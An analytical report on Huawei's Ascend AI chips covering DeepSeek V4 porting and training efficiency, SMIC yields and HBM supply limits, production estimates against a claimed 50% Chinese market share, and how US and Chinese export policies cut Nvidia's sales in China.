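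A new kernel can run and still give wrong answers, so *ds4 ascend* compared intermediate results with those from an ordinary processor to find where they diverged. One bug deleted a temporary table while the chip was still reading it. Another removed small sets of parameters from the cache. The project aimed to get correct results before working on speed.

Getting a correct model to run fast can take longer still. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by the AI Training Platform Team of the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes further training of V4-Pro on Huawei's 384-chip SuperPoD. A single training step launched 206,503 kernels. The standard matrix kernels kept the chip's matrix units busy at least 85% of the time. The kernel for the training stage of V4's sparse attention took longest, at 17% of computing time. It spent most of that time moving data and working out which data to fetch, and used the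 chip's arithmetic units for less than a tenth of it. Converting numbers between formats took another 6% of computing time, in about 40,000 separate calls.

Large models also require dividing the work among chips. Communication took up 52% of the Shenzhen team's total kernel running time. Traffic between experts, which Huawei's fast links are meant to help, made up only 14.5% of that communication, and the team credits the SuperPoD's network for keeping it low. Most of the rest came from combining partial results and passing work from one stage of the model to the next.

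The Shenzhen team also had to order the work differently from DeepSeek, which trains with a schedule called DualPipe that overlaps communication with computing. The team rejected a version of DualPipe because each chip would have had to hold two sections of the model, and memory was already nearly full. The team treats each of the 910C's two dies as a separate processor with 64 gigabytes of memory. Another reason was that the schedule would have sped up traffic between experts, which was not the bottleneck.

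Software converted to run on Huawei's Ascend chips also needs continuing maintenance. vLLM, a popular program for serving models, runs on Ascend through a separate plug-in that replaces large parts of the original, and developers have to update the plug-in as vLLM changes. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* says the plug-in only partly matches the features of the CUDA version, which runs on Nvidia chips, and that the match varies by release.

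### Whether frontier labs still need CUDA

Liao Heng of HiSilicon argued in September that this obstacle was disappearing. Liao told reporters that in the past 18 months, models had become too complex and fine-grained for developers to get good performance from PyTorch alone. Developers now have to write large custom kernels, Liao said, and frontier labs do so in newer languages whose compilers can target different chips. In 芯智讯's transcript, Liao said that frontier labs no longer consider CUDA important. In 虎嗅's version, Liao said only that they value it less than they did two years ago.

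The design of DeepSeek's V4 would have produced hundreds of small PyTorch operations, but DeepSeek replaced the vast majority with larger kernels written in TileLang. DeepSeek calls TileLang "a simpler programming model" than Nvidia's CUDA and wants a language that works on every chip.

V4's launch also supports Liao's reasoning about complex models. Nvidia's inference software did not work well with V4, and SemiAnalysis had to repair some of Nvidia's code. AMD's software also had problems for the first few days. When a model uses new operations, nobody has a finished library for them, so years of accumulated CUDA code help less.

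But writing a kernel in a portable language doesn't make it fast on every chip. The Shenzhen team found that kernels written in Triton, another such language, gave correct results on Ascend but made poor use of its on-chip memory, so the team rewrote them in AscendC. DeepSeek released separate Ascend versions of its libraries in September, five months after V4, with more help from Huawei's engineers than most other labs can expect.

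CANN's public community is growing but still small, with about 3,500 monthly active developers in July and 67 projects, according to 钛媒体's *昇腾950超节点真机首展，专为万亿级大模型训练与高并发推理设计* (2026). Because CUDA's community is larger, AI models that write code have learned from far more public kernels for CUDA than for Ascend, so the Shenzhen team had to build a specialised AI agent to improve its kernels.

Liao is probably right that CUDA matters less to DeepSeek than it used to, particularly for inference. There is little evidence that this is true of frontier labs in general, because DeepSeek is the only one whose move away from CUDA is well documented.

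### Training efficiency on Ascend

Researchers usually measure training efficiency as model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), the number of operations a model needs divided by the number its chips could have done in the same time at their rated speed. If a chip is rated at 800 trillion operations a second and completes 240 trillion useful ones each second, its MFU is 30%.

| Work | Model | Ascend hardware | MFU |
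|---|---|---|---|
| *Pangu Ultra MoE*, May 2025 | Huawei's mixture-of-experts language model | about 6,000 processors | 30.0% |
| *TurboGR*, May 2026 | two recommendation models | 910B | 24.7% and 39.3% |
| *SLAI T-Rex*, July 2026, public recipe | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 910C, in a 384-chip SuperPoD | 11.7% |
| *SLAI T-Rex*, after optimisation | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 910C, in a 384-chip SuperPoD | 34.2% |

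*Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) is the best evidence that a very large model can be fully trained on Ascend chips. Huawei's researchers used thousands of processors and reported results comparable to DeepSeek's R1. However, they work at the same company as the chip's designers, so outside developers may not get the same results. *TurboGR* (2026) is less relevant because its models predict what users will like and are thousands of times smaller than V4-Pro.

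Meta reported 38–43% efficiency in 2024 for its largest Llama 3 model, trained on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100s. That model used all its parameters for every token, which makes high efficiency easier to reach. The Shenzhen team's 34% is therefore respectable, and the gap with Nvidia in well-tuned training looks fairly modest. A lab without kernel specialists might expect something closer to the 12% the team got from the public recipe.

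Pre-training V4-Pro on 10,000 910C cards would take about 42 days at 34% of the chip's rated speed of 781 trillion operations a second, and about 123 days at 12%. These estimates assume that the Shenzhen team's results would hold on a much larger cluster and that no time would be lost to failures.

Ten thousand cards are less than 2% of what Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026. Xu told reporters that the use of Ascend for training depended on how many chips Huawei could supply, not on how hard it pushed developers. Supply matters because labs need cards for inference and many experiments as well as the final training run. But Huawei had probably shipped enough 910Cs for a run of V4-Pro's size well before April 2026, so software and reliability look like the larger obstacles for that model.

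MFU figures from different teams are only roughly comparable. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), which describes tests on the same type of SuperPoD, counts only the experts that the model uses. Counting all of V4-Pro's parameters instead would inflate the result about 33 times. MFU also depends on the peak speed assumed. *HyperParallel-FSDP* uses about 353 trillion operations a second per chip, apparently meaning one die, while Huawei's rating for the whole machine works out at about 390. If the Shenzhen team used the lower peak, its 34% would be 31% of Huawei's rating.

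### The other developers

The evidence on Moonshot, Zhipu, Alibaba and ByteDance is much thinner than on DeepSeek, and some of it comes from what they buy.

| Developer | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | probably mostly Nvidia for V4; part of V4-Flash on Ascend, according to Huawei | Ascend 950DT in live use; its software also supports Nvidia |
| Moonshot | CUDA or Google's TPUs, according to *SLAI T-Rex* | unclear |
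| Zhipu | CUDA or Google's TPUs for GLM-5, according to *SLAI T-Rex* | reportedly adapted to Ascend |
| Alibaba | unclear | its own T-Head chips; has reportedly reserved Ascend 950PRs |
| ByteDance | unclear, but uses a large Nvidia cluster in Malaysia | unclear |

The entries for Moonshot and Zhipu are based on one sentence in *SLAI T-Rex*, which cites technical reports by Moonshot's Kimi team and Zhipu's GLM-5 team as examples of work closely tied to CUDA or TPUs. That sentence is about post-training, the later stage that turns a general model into a useful assistant. Neither company is likely to have pre-trained on Ascend and then switched to other chips, but the sentence doesn't rule it out. A 中财网 summary of brokers' notes lists Zhipu among the developers that have adapted models to Ascend, but it is unclear from the summary whether this was for training or inference.

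Alibaba reportedly ordered the 950PR, which Huawei designed for recommendation systems and prefill, the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's input. Large orders for this chip could therefore put Huawei well ahead in sales while having little effect on which companies train AI models on Nvidia chips.

In July, Huawei claimed that its 384-chip SuperPoD was the only Chinese machine of its kind to have trained a state-of-the-art model, according to *华为昇腾384超节点商用超750套，950超节点“接棒”* (李, 2026). The article doesn't name the model, and the claim compares the SuperPoD with other Chinese systems, not with Nvidia's. A week later, Nvidia still dominated frontier training, according to Li's headline in DIGITIMES.

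### Whether the 950DT is shipping

Huawei expects its 950DT chip to change this. The chip is designed for training and for decode, the stage of inference in which a model generates its answer. When Xu spoke in September, 950DT systems were still in testing, with large-scale supply due around the turn of the year. Xu called the training results so far quite good and expected many models to be trained on these systems from 2027.

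By 1 December DeepSeek was serving customers on 950DT machines, according to Chu. The machines' product code includes the number 128, which fits the 128-chip system that DeepSeek and Huawei developed together. At least some 950DTs have therefore moved from testing into commercial use, roughly on Xu's schedule. DeepSeek hasn't said how many it has, and one customer's use of a system it helped to develop is weak evidence that Huawei is supplying the chip in volume.

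Other reports don't show whether volume supply of the 950DT has begun. Huawei said in June that the chip would reach its cloud service later in the year, according to TechRadar's *Huawei just dropped a major AI chip surprise* (2026). 中财网 reported on 30 November that China Telecom had installed Ascend 950 SuperPoDs in a pool of 10,000 cards, but the article doesn't say whether the cards are 950PRs or 950DTs. If they are 950DTs, a pool that size would be good evidence that volume supply had begun.

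DeepSeek's live service also tests decode rather than training, where one faulty chip can stall thousands of others. No developer other than Huawei has yet shown that the 950DT can handle a long pre-training run.

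## Checking whether Huawei can make enough chips

To finish 2026 with half of China's AI chip market, Huawei would have to ship 1.44 to 1.81 million Ascend cards between July and December. By the best production estimate, it would have about 930,000 to ship. SMIC could probably make enough processor dies for that 50% share if it gave Huawei enough of its capacity, but Huawei almost certainly can't get enough memory for that many cards.

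### Making the dies

The most advanced machines for printing circuits use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which can produce very fine lines in one pass. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints the finest layers in several passes. This takes longer, costs more and makes defects more likely.

SMIC's newest process in mass production, N+3, works well enough for phone chips, and SMIC uses it to make Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. Ahmad and Wagner (2026) report in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* that N+3 matches the density of TSMC's N6 process. The research firm TechInsights took the Kirin 9030 apart and reports in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* that N+3 falls well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes.

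AI chips are harder to make than phone chips because their dies are much larger. If defects land at random, the share of working dies (the yield) is e^(−area × defects per unit of area). In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies the same defect rate to Huawei's AI chips, each of which needs two processor dies.

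| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies that fit on a 300 mm wafer | about 80 | about 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Two-die chips per wafer | 7 | 25 |

The smaller die lets Huawei get about 3.5 times as many chips from each wafer. The real gain may be lower, because Epoch expects SMIC to make the 950 on N+3, a new process, and new processes usually have more defects than older ones.

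TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued in March that N+3 would not be viable for such chips because too few dies would work. Huawei had the 950PR in mass production that quarter, so the process is at least usable, though perhaps at a cost that few companies without Huawei's priorities would accept. According to TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question*, Chinese companies could reach reasonable yields by making smaller dies and joining them with advanced packaging, an approach similar to Huawei's.

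SMIC doesn't publish its yields on AI chips. The lowest reported yield is 20%, for Cambricon's dies, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of the dies that fail may still be good enough for a slower product.

The most detailed public estimate of SMIC's capacity is from September 2025. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, written for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these estimates conservative. The estimates cover every chip SMIC makes on its 7-nanometre-class and better processes, including Huawei's phone processors and other companies' AI chips.

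### From wafers to finished cards

Packaging causes further losses, because a failed package usually wastes working dies and memory. Epoch assumes 80% of packages succeed, so Huawei would need parts for 125 cards to finish 100. Packaging is otherwise unlikely to be a bottleneck. Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have done this kind of work for foreign customers for decades, and export controls restrict it less than chipmaking.

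The next table shows estimates of how many 950 cards Huawei could make if it had enough memory. In the low case, Ascend has Cambricon's yield and gets about a tenth of SMIC's advanced wafers. In the high case, Ascend has the 35% yield from Epoch's example and gets 20,000 wafers a month, the most that Patel and colleagues thought it would need.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a month | 5,000 | 20,000 |
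| Dies a month, at 143 per wafer | 715,000 | 2.86 million |
| Working dies | 143,000 (20%) | 1.0 million (35%) |
| Pairs of dies | 71,500 | 500,000 |
| Finished cards a month, at 80% | 57,000 | 400,000 |
| Finished cards in six months | 343,000 | 2.4 million |
| Finished cards in a year | 686,000 | 4.8 million |

The range is wide because nobody outside the two companies knows how many wafers SMIC makes for Huawei. The high case is more than enough for a 50% share, and the low case is less than Huawei shipped in the first half. To reach 50%, Huawei would need between 12,000 wafers a month (assuming the higher yield and a market that doesn't grow) and 26,000 (assuming the lower yield and the growth IDC forecast). That is 20–44% of SMIC's advanced capacity for 2026. SMIC would have to turn away other customers, but it would not need a technical breakthrough.

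Huawei is also building its own factories, which may give it another source of wafers. Patel and colleagues cited reporting that these factories' combined output could exceed SMIC's in 2026. But they also wrote that SMIC still made all of China's high-volume Ascend and Kirin chips, so any contribution from Huawei's own factories in 2026 is uncertain.

When Xu spoke in September, Huawei could no longer raise its 2026 output much. Epoch assumes it takes five months to go from starting a memory wafer to finishing an Ascend chip. If processor wafers take about as long, SMIC had to start nearly all the wafers for 2026's cards by the end of July.

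### What Huawei had in stock

Much of Huawei's output has so far relied on foreign parts. Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei got more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC through another company, in violation of US export controls.

Those dies could have supplied almost all the Ascend chips Huawei made in 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis counted 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and expected 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the two-die 910C. If a fifth of packages failed, making both years' chips would have taken about 2.5 million dies. Huawei's 2025 sales are therefore weak evidence of how many dies SMIC can make.

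In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026. Epoch estimates 430,000 more 910Cs in 2026, which would need another 1.1 million dies. That brings the three-year total to about 3.5 million dies, so at least 600,000 must have come from SMIC.

The stock of foreign memory matters more. In December 2024 Washington announced controls on HBM exports to China, but companies had about a month before they had to comply fully. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in that month, according to Patel and colleagues, and China accumulated 13 million in all. A 910C uses eight. Epoch estimates how much was left for Huawei at the start of 2026 in three steps:

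- Huawei's share: 13 million stacks × 80% × 16 GB = 166 million GB
- Used in late 2024 and 2025: (300,000 910Bs × 64 GB + 610,000 910Cs × 128 GB) ÷ 80% packaging yield = 122 million GB
- Left over: about 45 million GB, enough for 280,000 910Cs after packaging losses

Epoch then adds 150,000 chips because it thinks Huawei used smuggled memory in 2025 and saved some of its stock. The result depends heavily on Epoch's assumption that Huawei gets 80% of the stacks. With 90%, Huawei could make 130,000 more 910Cs in 2026, and with 70%, 130,000 fewer.

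Epoch expects Huawei to use up this stock of memory in 2026. In August, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reported that no more 910Cs were available, which fits that forecast. But the 910C could also have sold out because customers had reserved cards that Huawei had yet to make, so some memory may have been left. The stock is probably nearly gone, though no outsider has counted it.

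### Memory from CXMT and Huawei

Huawei's main hope for replacing foreign HBM is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. HBM stacks are made of DRAM dies.

According to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), CXMT's revenue rose to 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, seven times as much as a year earlier, and its chief executive reported better yields. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that CXMT announced mass production of its fifth-generation DRAM in September.

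These results are mostly about ordinary DRAM, which made up about 99% of CXMT's revenue in 2025. At the end of that year, only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month were for HBM, according to *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (2026). Wang, Xie and Patel, who wrote it, expected HBM to account for 30,000 of 350,000 monthly wafers by the end of 2026 and 55,000 by the end of 2027.

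CXMT also loses most of the HBM it starts making. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of its DRAM dies for HBM3 are usable and that stacking succeeds 70% of the time, for a total yield of about 25%. Dies crack, warp or bond badly during stacking, and taller stacks make these problems worse.

CXMT has little financial reason to hurry with HBM. Ordinary DRAM gives it more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM, at a higher profit margin. Its IPO prospectus doesn't list HBM among the projects the company plans to fund. Wang and colleagues expect the Chinese government to push CXMT towards HBM anyway, because the country's AI chipmakers need it.

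Huawei has its own brand of memory for the 950DT, but it doesn't necessarily have a separate supply. Most likely, Huawei designs the memory and CXMT makes most of the dies, with some from a smaller company, XMC, or from smugglers. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that Huawei was shipping HBM without naming its source and that no Chinese maker was producing HBM in volume yet. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to use a custom HBM design that is faster than the industry standard.

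Huawei's other solution is to do without HBM, as it apparently has in the 950PR. Epoch believes this chip uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, which CXMT already makes in large amounts.

### How many cards the memory allows

Epoch's estimate for 2026 adds up the cards that each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Memory | Cards |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | LPDDR or similar, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
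| 910C | foreign HBM from stock, or saved by using smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million |

The last row is the most speculative because Epoch based its smuggling estimate on unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors and an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte.

The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. That figure is not fully independent of Epoch's, because half of Epoch's total is Huawei's own reported plan for the 950PR. The 2025 figures are better support. Epoch's estimate of 800,000 and SemiAnalysis's forecast of 805,000 were both within 2% of the 812,000 cards IDC counted.

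Bloomberg reported higher planned output for the 910C, about 600,000 in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. But many of the 950DTs in Epoch's figures may not ship in 2026, because Xu expected large-scale supply only at the end of that year or early in 2027. The table assumes that every card Huawei makes is sold in China.

| Case | Cards in 2026 | Left for July–December | Share if the market doesn't grow | Share if it grows as IDC forecast |
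|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's estimate, no 950DTs | 1.18 million | 608,000 | 29% | 25% |
| Epoch's estimate | 1.5 million | 928,000 | 37% | 32% |
| Epoch's estimate, with 600,000 910Cs | 1.67 million | 1.1 million | 42% | 35% |
| A 50% share | 2.01–2.38 million | 1.44–1.81 million | 50% | 50% |

Even the best production case puts Huawei's share well below 50%. If Huawei had made enough extra 950DTs to close the gap between Epoch's main estimate and 50%, CXMT and XMC would have had to supply three to five times as much HBM as Epoch expected. Closing the gap with 950PRs would have taken 68–118% more of those cards than Huawei planned for the whole year.

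Xu's claim that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia fits Huawei's production far better than the 50% figure does. Nvidia shipped 678,000 cards in the first half of the year, so with 1.5 million cards, Huawei would finish the year ahead if Nvidia shipped fewer than 822,000 in the second half. If Huawei's 950DTs are excluded, that threshold falls to 502,000.

### Whether memory is the tightest limit

Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that HBM, not processor dies, would hold Huawei back. They noted that Beijing had asked Washington in trade talks to relax controls on HBM, but not on lithography machines or access to TSMC, and a government would normally ask first for what its companies lack most.

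Prices also support this view. By September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20–50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report. Insiders told Reuters that the cost of HBM was to blame, and Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices too. The new price is nearly double the $20,000 that Epoch assumed, so the 950DT is much worse value relative to Nvidia's B300 than Epoch's comparison suggests.

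However, Patel and colleagues' forecast, based on the HBM shortage, was too low. They expected that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even 1 million Ascend chips in 2026. Huawei shipped 572,000 in the first half and would pass 1.1 million for the year at that pace. They had dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference, but Huawei built its highest-volume chip around it. Leftover and smuggled HBM may also have helped.

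Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argued in July that SMIC's limited capacity was a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design. SMIC used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter and was raising prices, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. That percentage includes older processes, so it is only indirect evidence about the lines that make Ascend chips.

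The 950PR needs SMIC's dies but apparently no HBM, so it should be easy to get if HBM is Huawei's only problem. But Xu told reporters in September that the amount available on the market was not very large. Either SMIC can't make enough dies for it, or ordinary memory is scarce too. A memory shortage is quite possible, since Wang and colleagues expected the world's DRAM supply to fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and by more in 2027.

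The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the memory argument, in which HBM is very probably the tightest limit on the 910C and 950DT, the chips Huawei needs for training and for generating answers quickly. For the 950PR, the limit could be either dies or ordinary memory. If CXMT solved its HBM problems now, Huawei would need many more wafers from SMIC to benefit fully, and several other chipmakers want the same wafers.

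### Xu on the shortage

Judging by Xu's remarks, supply is Huawei's central problem. In 芯智讯's transcript, he says that Huawei can supply only as much as it makes and wants its suppliers to expand faster. He said Huawei's output was already large by the standards of its telecoms and computing businesses, but very small compared with what customers wanted for AI.

A reporter asked Xu what was holding production back, and in 虎嗅's version the question also mentions Ascend's manufacturing process. Xu answered that China's bottlenecks were basically the same as the rest of the world's and gave optical modules and memory as examples of shortages. He didn't mention SMIC, yields or export controls in that answer. This fits with memory being the main problem, but Huawei also has good reasons not to discuss its foundry's weaknesses in public.

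Xu expected world supply and demand to balance around 2029, and perhaps later in China. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, was slightly more optimistic in November. He expected AI chip supply to stay tight through 2027 and memory to reach balance in the middle or second half of 2028, according to RYT9's *SMIC มองอุตสาหกรรม AI ยังอยู่ช่วงเริ่มต้น*. The forecasts are compatible because Xu was talking about everything AI infrastructure needs. Both men's companies profit when customers believe they should order early.

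If Huawei does sell everything it makes, its market share depends more on how many chips it can produce than on how many buyers want. A better chip or a lower price would not raise its shipments until it could get more parts. Huawei could also lose share while demand for its chips was growing, if Nvidia or a Chinese rival found more supply.

### Sales outside China

Xu said that Huawei had no plans for a full international launch because it couldn't meet demand at home and was putting Chinese customers with urgent needs first. It had run tests and supplied small quantities in a few countries, serving a very limited number of customers who couldn't buy an alternative or wanted a second supplier.

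Malaysia's government was seriously considering Huawei's chips for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to keep national data under the country's control, according to a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* says that the state-linked company Telekom Malaysia manages the project, and that choosing Huawei would make Malaysia the first foreign government known to pick Chinese accelerators over American ones. Wang (2026) reported on 8 September, in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, that Malaysia was considering the 910C, but that it was unclear how many it would use and it had not announced a decision. Huawei was also competing to build an AI data centre for Egypt's government, according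 to InternetUA's longer text of the Bloomberg story.

Even a large Malaysian order would hardly affect Huawei's share in China. If the whole budget were spent on cards at Huawei's 2025 average price of $9,200, it would buy about 54,000, less than 4% of Epoch's estimate for 2026. The real number would be much smaller, since the project also needs buildings, servers and networks.

Huawei's small foreign sales are reasonable evidence of a shortage, because a company with spare cards would normally try to win its first foreign government customers. They are not conclusive, since US officials had warned other countries against buying Huawei's AI chips, and Xu would rather blame weak exports on strong demand at home than on American pressure. The shortage argument is more convincing because Malaysia was considering the 910C, which had already sold out in China. To supply Malaysia, Huawei would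 have to make more 910Cs from a shrinking stock of foreign memory or take them from Chinese customers who were already waiting.

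## Why Nvidia's sales in China fell

Jin's iXBT article names US export restrictions as the main cause of Nvidia's decline in China, which is fair for the years up to August 2025. Since then, Washington has permitted sales of the H20 and later the much faster H200, but the Chinese government has kept most of these chips out.

### How Washington narrowed what Nvidia could sell

The US rules of October 2022 required a licence for chips with both a total processing performance of at least 4,800 and a link speed to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. Nvidia lowered its link speed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800, then made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. Both chips kept their full 8-bit and 16-bit speed, so customers lost little unless they had to link many cards.

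In October 2023 Washington dropped the link-speed test, so the A800 and H800 needed licences too. The new rules also added lower limits for data-centre chips, including one at 2,400 units. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit these limits. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which, multiplied by 8, gives 2,368 units. The rules didn't limit memory speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 faster memory than the H100 had.

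Washington closed that gap in April 2025 by requiring a licence for the H20 and for any chip with similar memory or link speed. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended that month. It took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it no longer needed, according to Game Industry Library (2025), which summarises the company's accounts. The Trump administration reversed the decision three months later, as *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes. Nvidia got its first H20 licences in August, after agreeing to give the US government 15% of the revenue.

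Washington has never let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, in China. Nvidia was "disappointed" by this in late 2025, TrendForce noted. In January 2026 a House committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would write a two-year ban on Blackwell sales to China into law, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

### Controls that restrain Huawei

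US export restrictions also hinder Huawei. Washington put Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, so US companies needed a licence to supply it. In 2020 it extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories make with American tools, which barred TSMC from making Huawei's Ascend dies. The October 2022 rules covered chipmaking machines as well as AI chips, and the December 2024 controls covered high-bandwidth memory.

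Blocking the H20 gave Huawei more potential customers, but Huawei couldn't supply many of them because memory and chipmaking tools were blocked too. Jin's explanation applies only to the rules on Nvidia's chips. Without the rules on memory and tools, Huawei would probably have a larger market share.

Washington has been reluctant to add to the second set in 2026. The Commerce Department held off on putting more than 100 companies on the Entity List, including the memory maker CXMT, according to the Reuters report *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). Listing CXMT could have cut Huawei's future supply of high-bandwidth memory. In April, however, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill to limit China's access to "the most critical machines and parts" for advanced chips, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026).

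### Beijing turns against the H20

China's government wanted to replace foreign chips long before the United States restricted exports of AI chips. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, aimed for 70% self-sufficiency in core components and materials within ten years. Nvidia still dominated the Chinese market for most of that decade, so the policy can't explain the fall in its sales by itself. Private companies had little reason to switch to Chinese chips while they could buy better ones from Nvidia.

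The H20 ban gave the policy more force. In the account that ServerNews took from The Register, the ban alarmed Beijing, and officials began pressing companies to move to domestic accelerators while Nvidia was still waiting for permission to sell something better. The known steps against Nvidia came quickly:

- On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.
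- From August, officials restricted H20 purchases.
- In September, the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker card that Nvidia had made for China.
- In November, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

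Of Beijing's actions, only the summons was public. Reports of the September and November orders rely on unnamed sources, and Beijing has published no text showing how binding the orders were or which companies they covered. The evidence for the H20 restriction is stronger, because Nvidia described it in its accounts and could face legal trouble if it misled investors.

Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20 chips in the quarter to October 2025, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call*. That was 99% less than in the quarter before the US ban took hold, even though Washington had begun granting licences again.

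### The H200 arrives late

Trump said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. By then, Beijing had been steering companies away from the H20 for about four months, and its reported rule for state-funded data centres was a month old. The Associated Press report published by ABC News gives the same order of events.

The formal US rule followed in January 2026 and provided case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 units of total processing performance and 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The H200 qualified, at about 15,800 units and 4,800 gigabytes a second, but the B300 exceeds both limits.

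Under the permission, China could receive no more than half as many chips as Nvidia sold in the United States, and buyers could not use them for military purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reports that buyers also needed procedures for screening their own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The testing brought chips made in Taiwan into the United States, where Washington could charge its 25% tariff. The chips were probably routed this way because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports.

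The first delays came at least partly from the American side. By May the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but Nvidia had delivered none. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress on 14 July that "very few" had been shipped. Kessler had also pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to three people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which suggests some applications had been held up in Washington.

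By summer, Beijing's limits were much tighter than Washington's. In July, Chinese officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission for limited numbers of H200s to train models, but should prefer Chinese chips for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, according to another Reuters report, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026). The first import licences came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. If all ten companies had the same allowance, Washington would allow them up to a million H200s in total, while Beijing might approve less than a fifth of that number.

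Kessler's July exports could have preceded Beijing's first import licences in August if the early chips went to Hong Kong, which has its own customs system. Two people told Reuters in November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there, waiting for approval to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

Nvidia's revenue gives some reason to doubt the figure of 600,000 chips, or at least to doubt that Nvidia had sold them. It sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed data-centre chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Sales in the previous quarter were less than $0.9 billion, so the total was under $3.3 billion, or at most $5,500 per chip for 600,000 chips. That is far below Huawei's average of about $9,200 for slower cards. Nvidia may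 still own most of the stockpile. It reported that its worldwide inventories grew by $10.2 billion between January and July, so it could have been holding a large number of H200s. The two sources may also have overestimated the number of chips.

On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume, but she gave no reason. A stockpile close to 600,000 would be enough to explain the halt, though nothing public rules out a new objection from either government.

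Washington had tightened its rules on chips outside China a day earlier. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that the remote-access rule requires foreign data centres serving Chinese companies to identify their end users. The rule may reduce the computing power Chinese companies can rent, but it came far too late to explain Nvidia's falling sales in China.

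### Which government was in the way

The table shows the two governments' positions alongside Nvidia's sales of the best chip it was trying to sell to China at the time.

| Period | Washington | Beijing | Nvidia's sales of the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to mid-April 2025 | H20 allowed | no known restriction | $4.6 billion |
| Mid-April to mid-August 2025 | H20 blocked | security summons on 31 July | none to China in the quarter to July |
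| Mid-August to October 2025 | H20 licensed | H20 restricted | about $50 million in the quarter |
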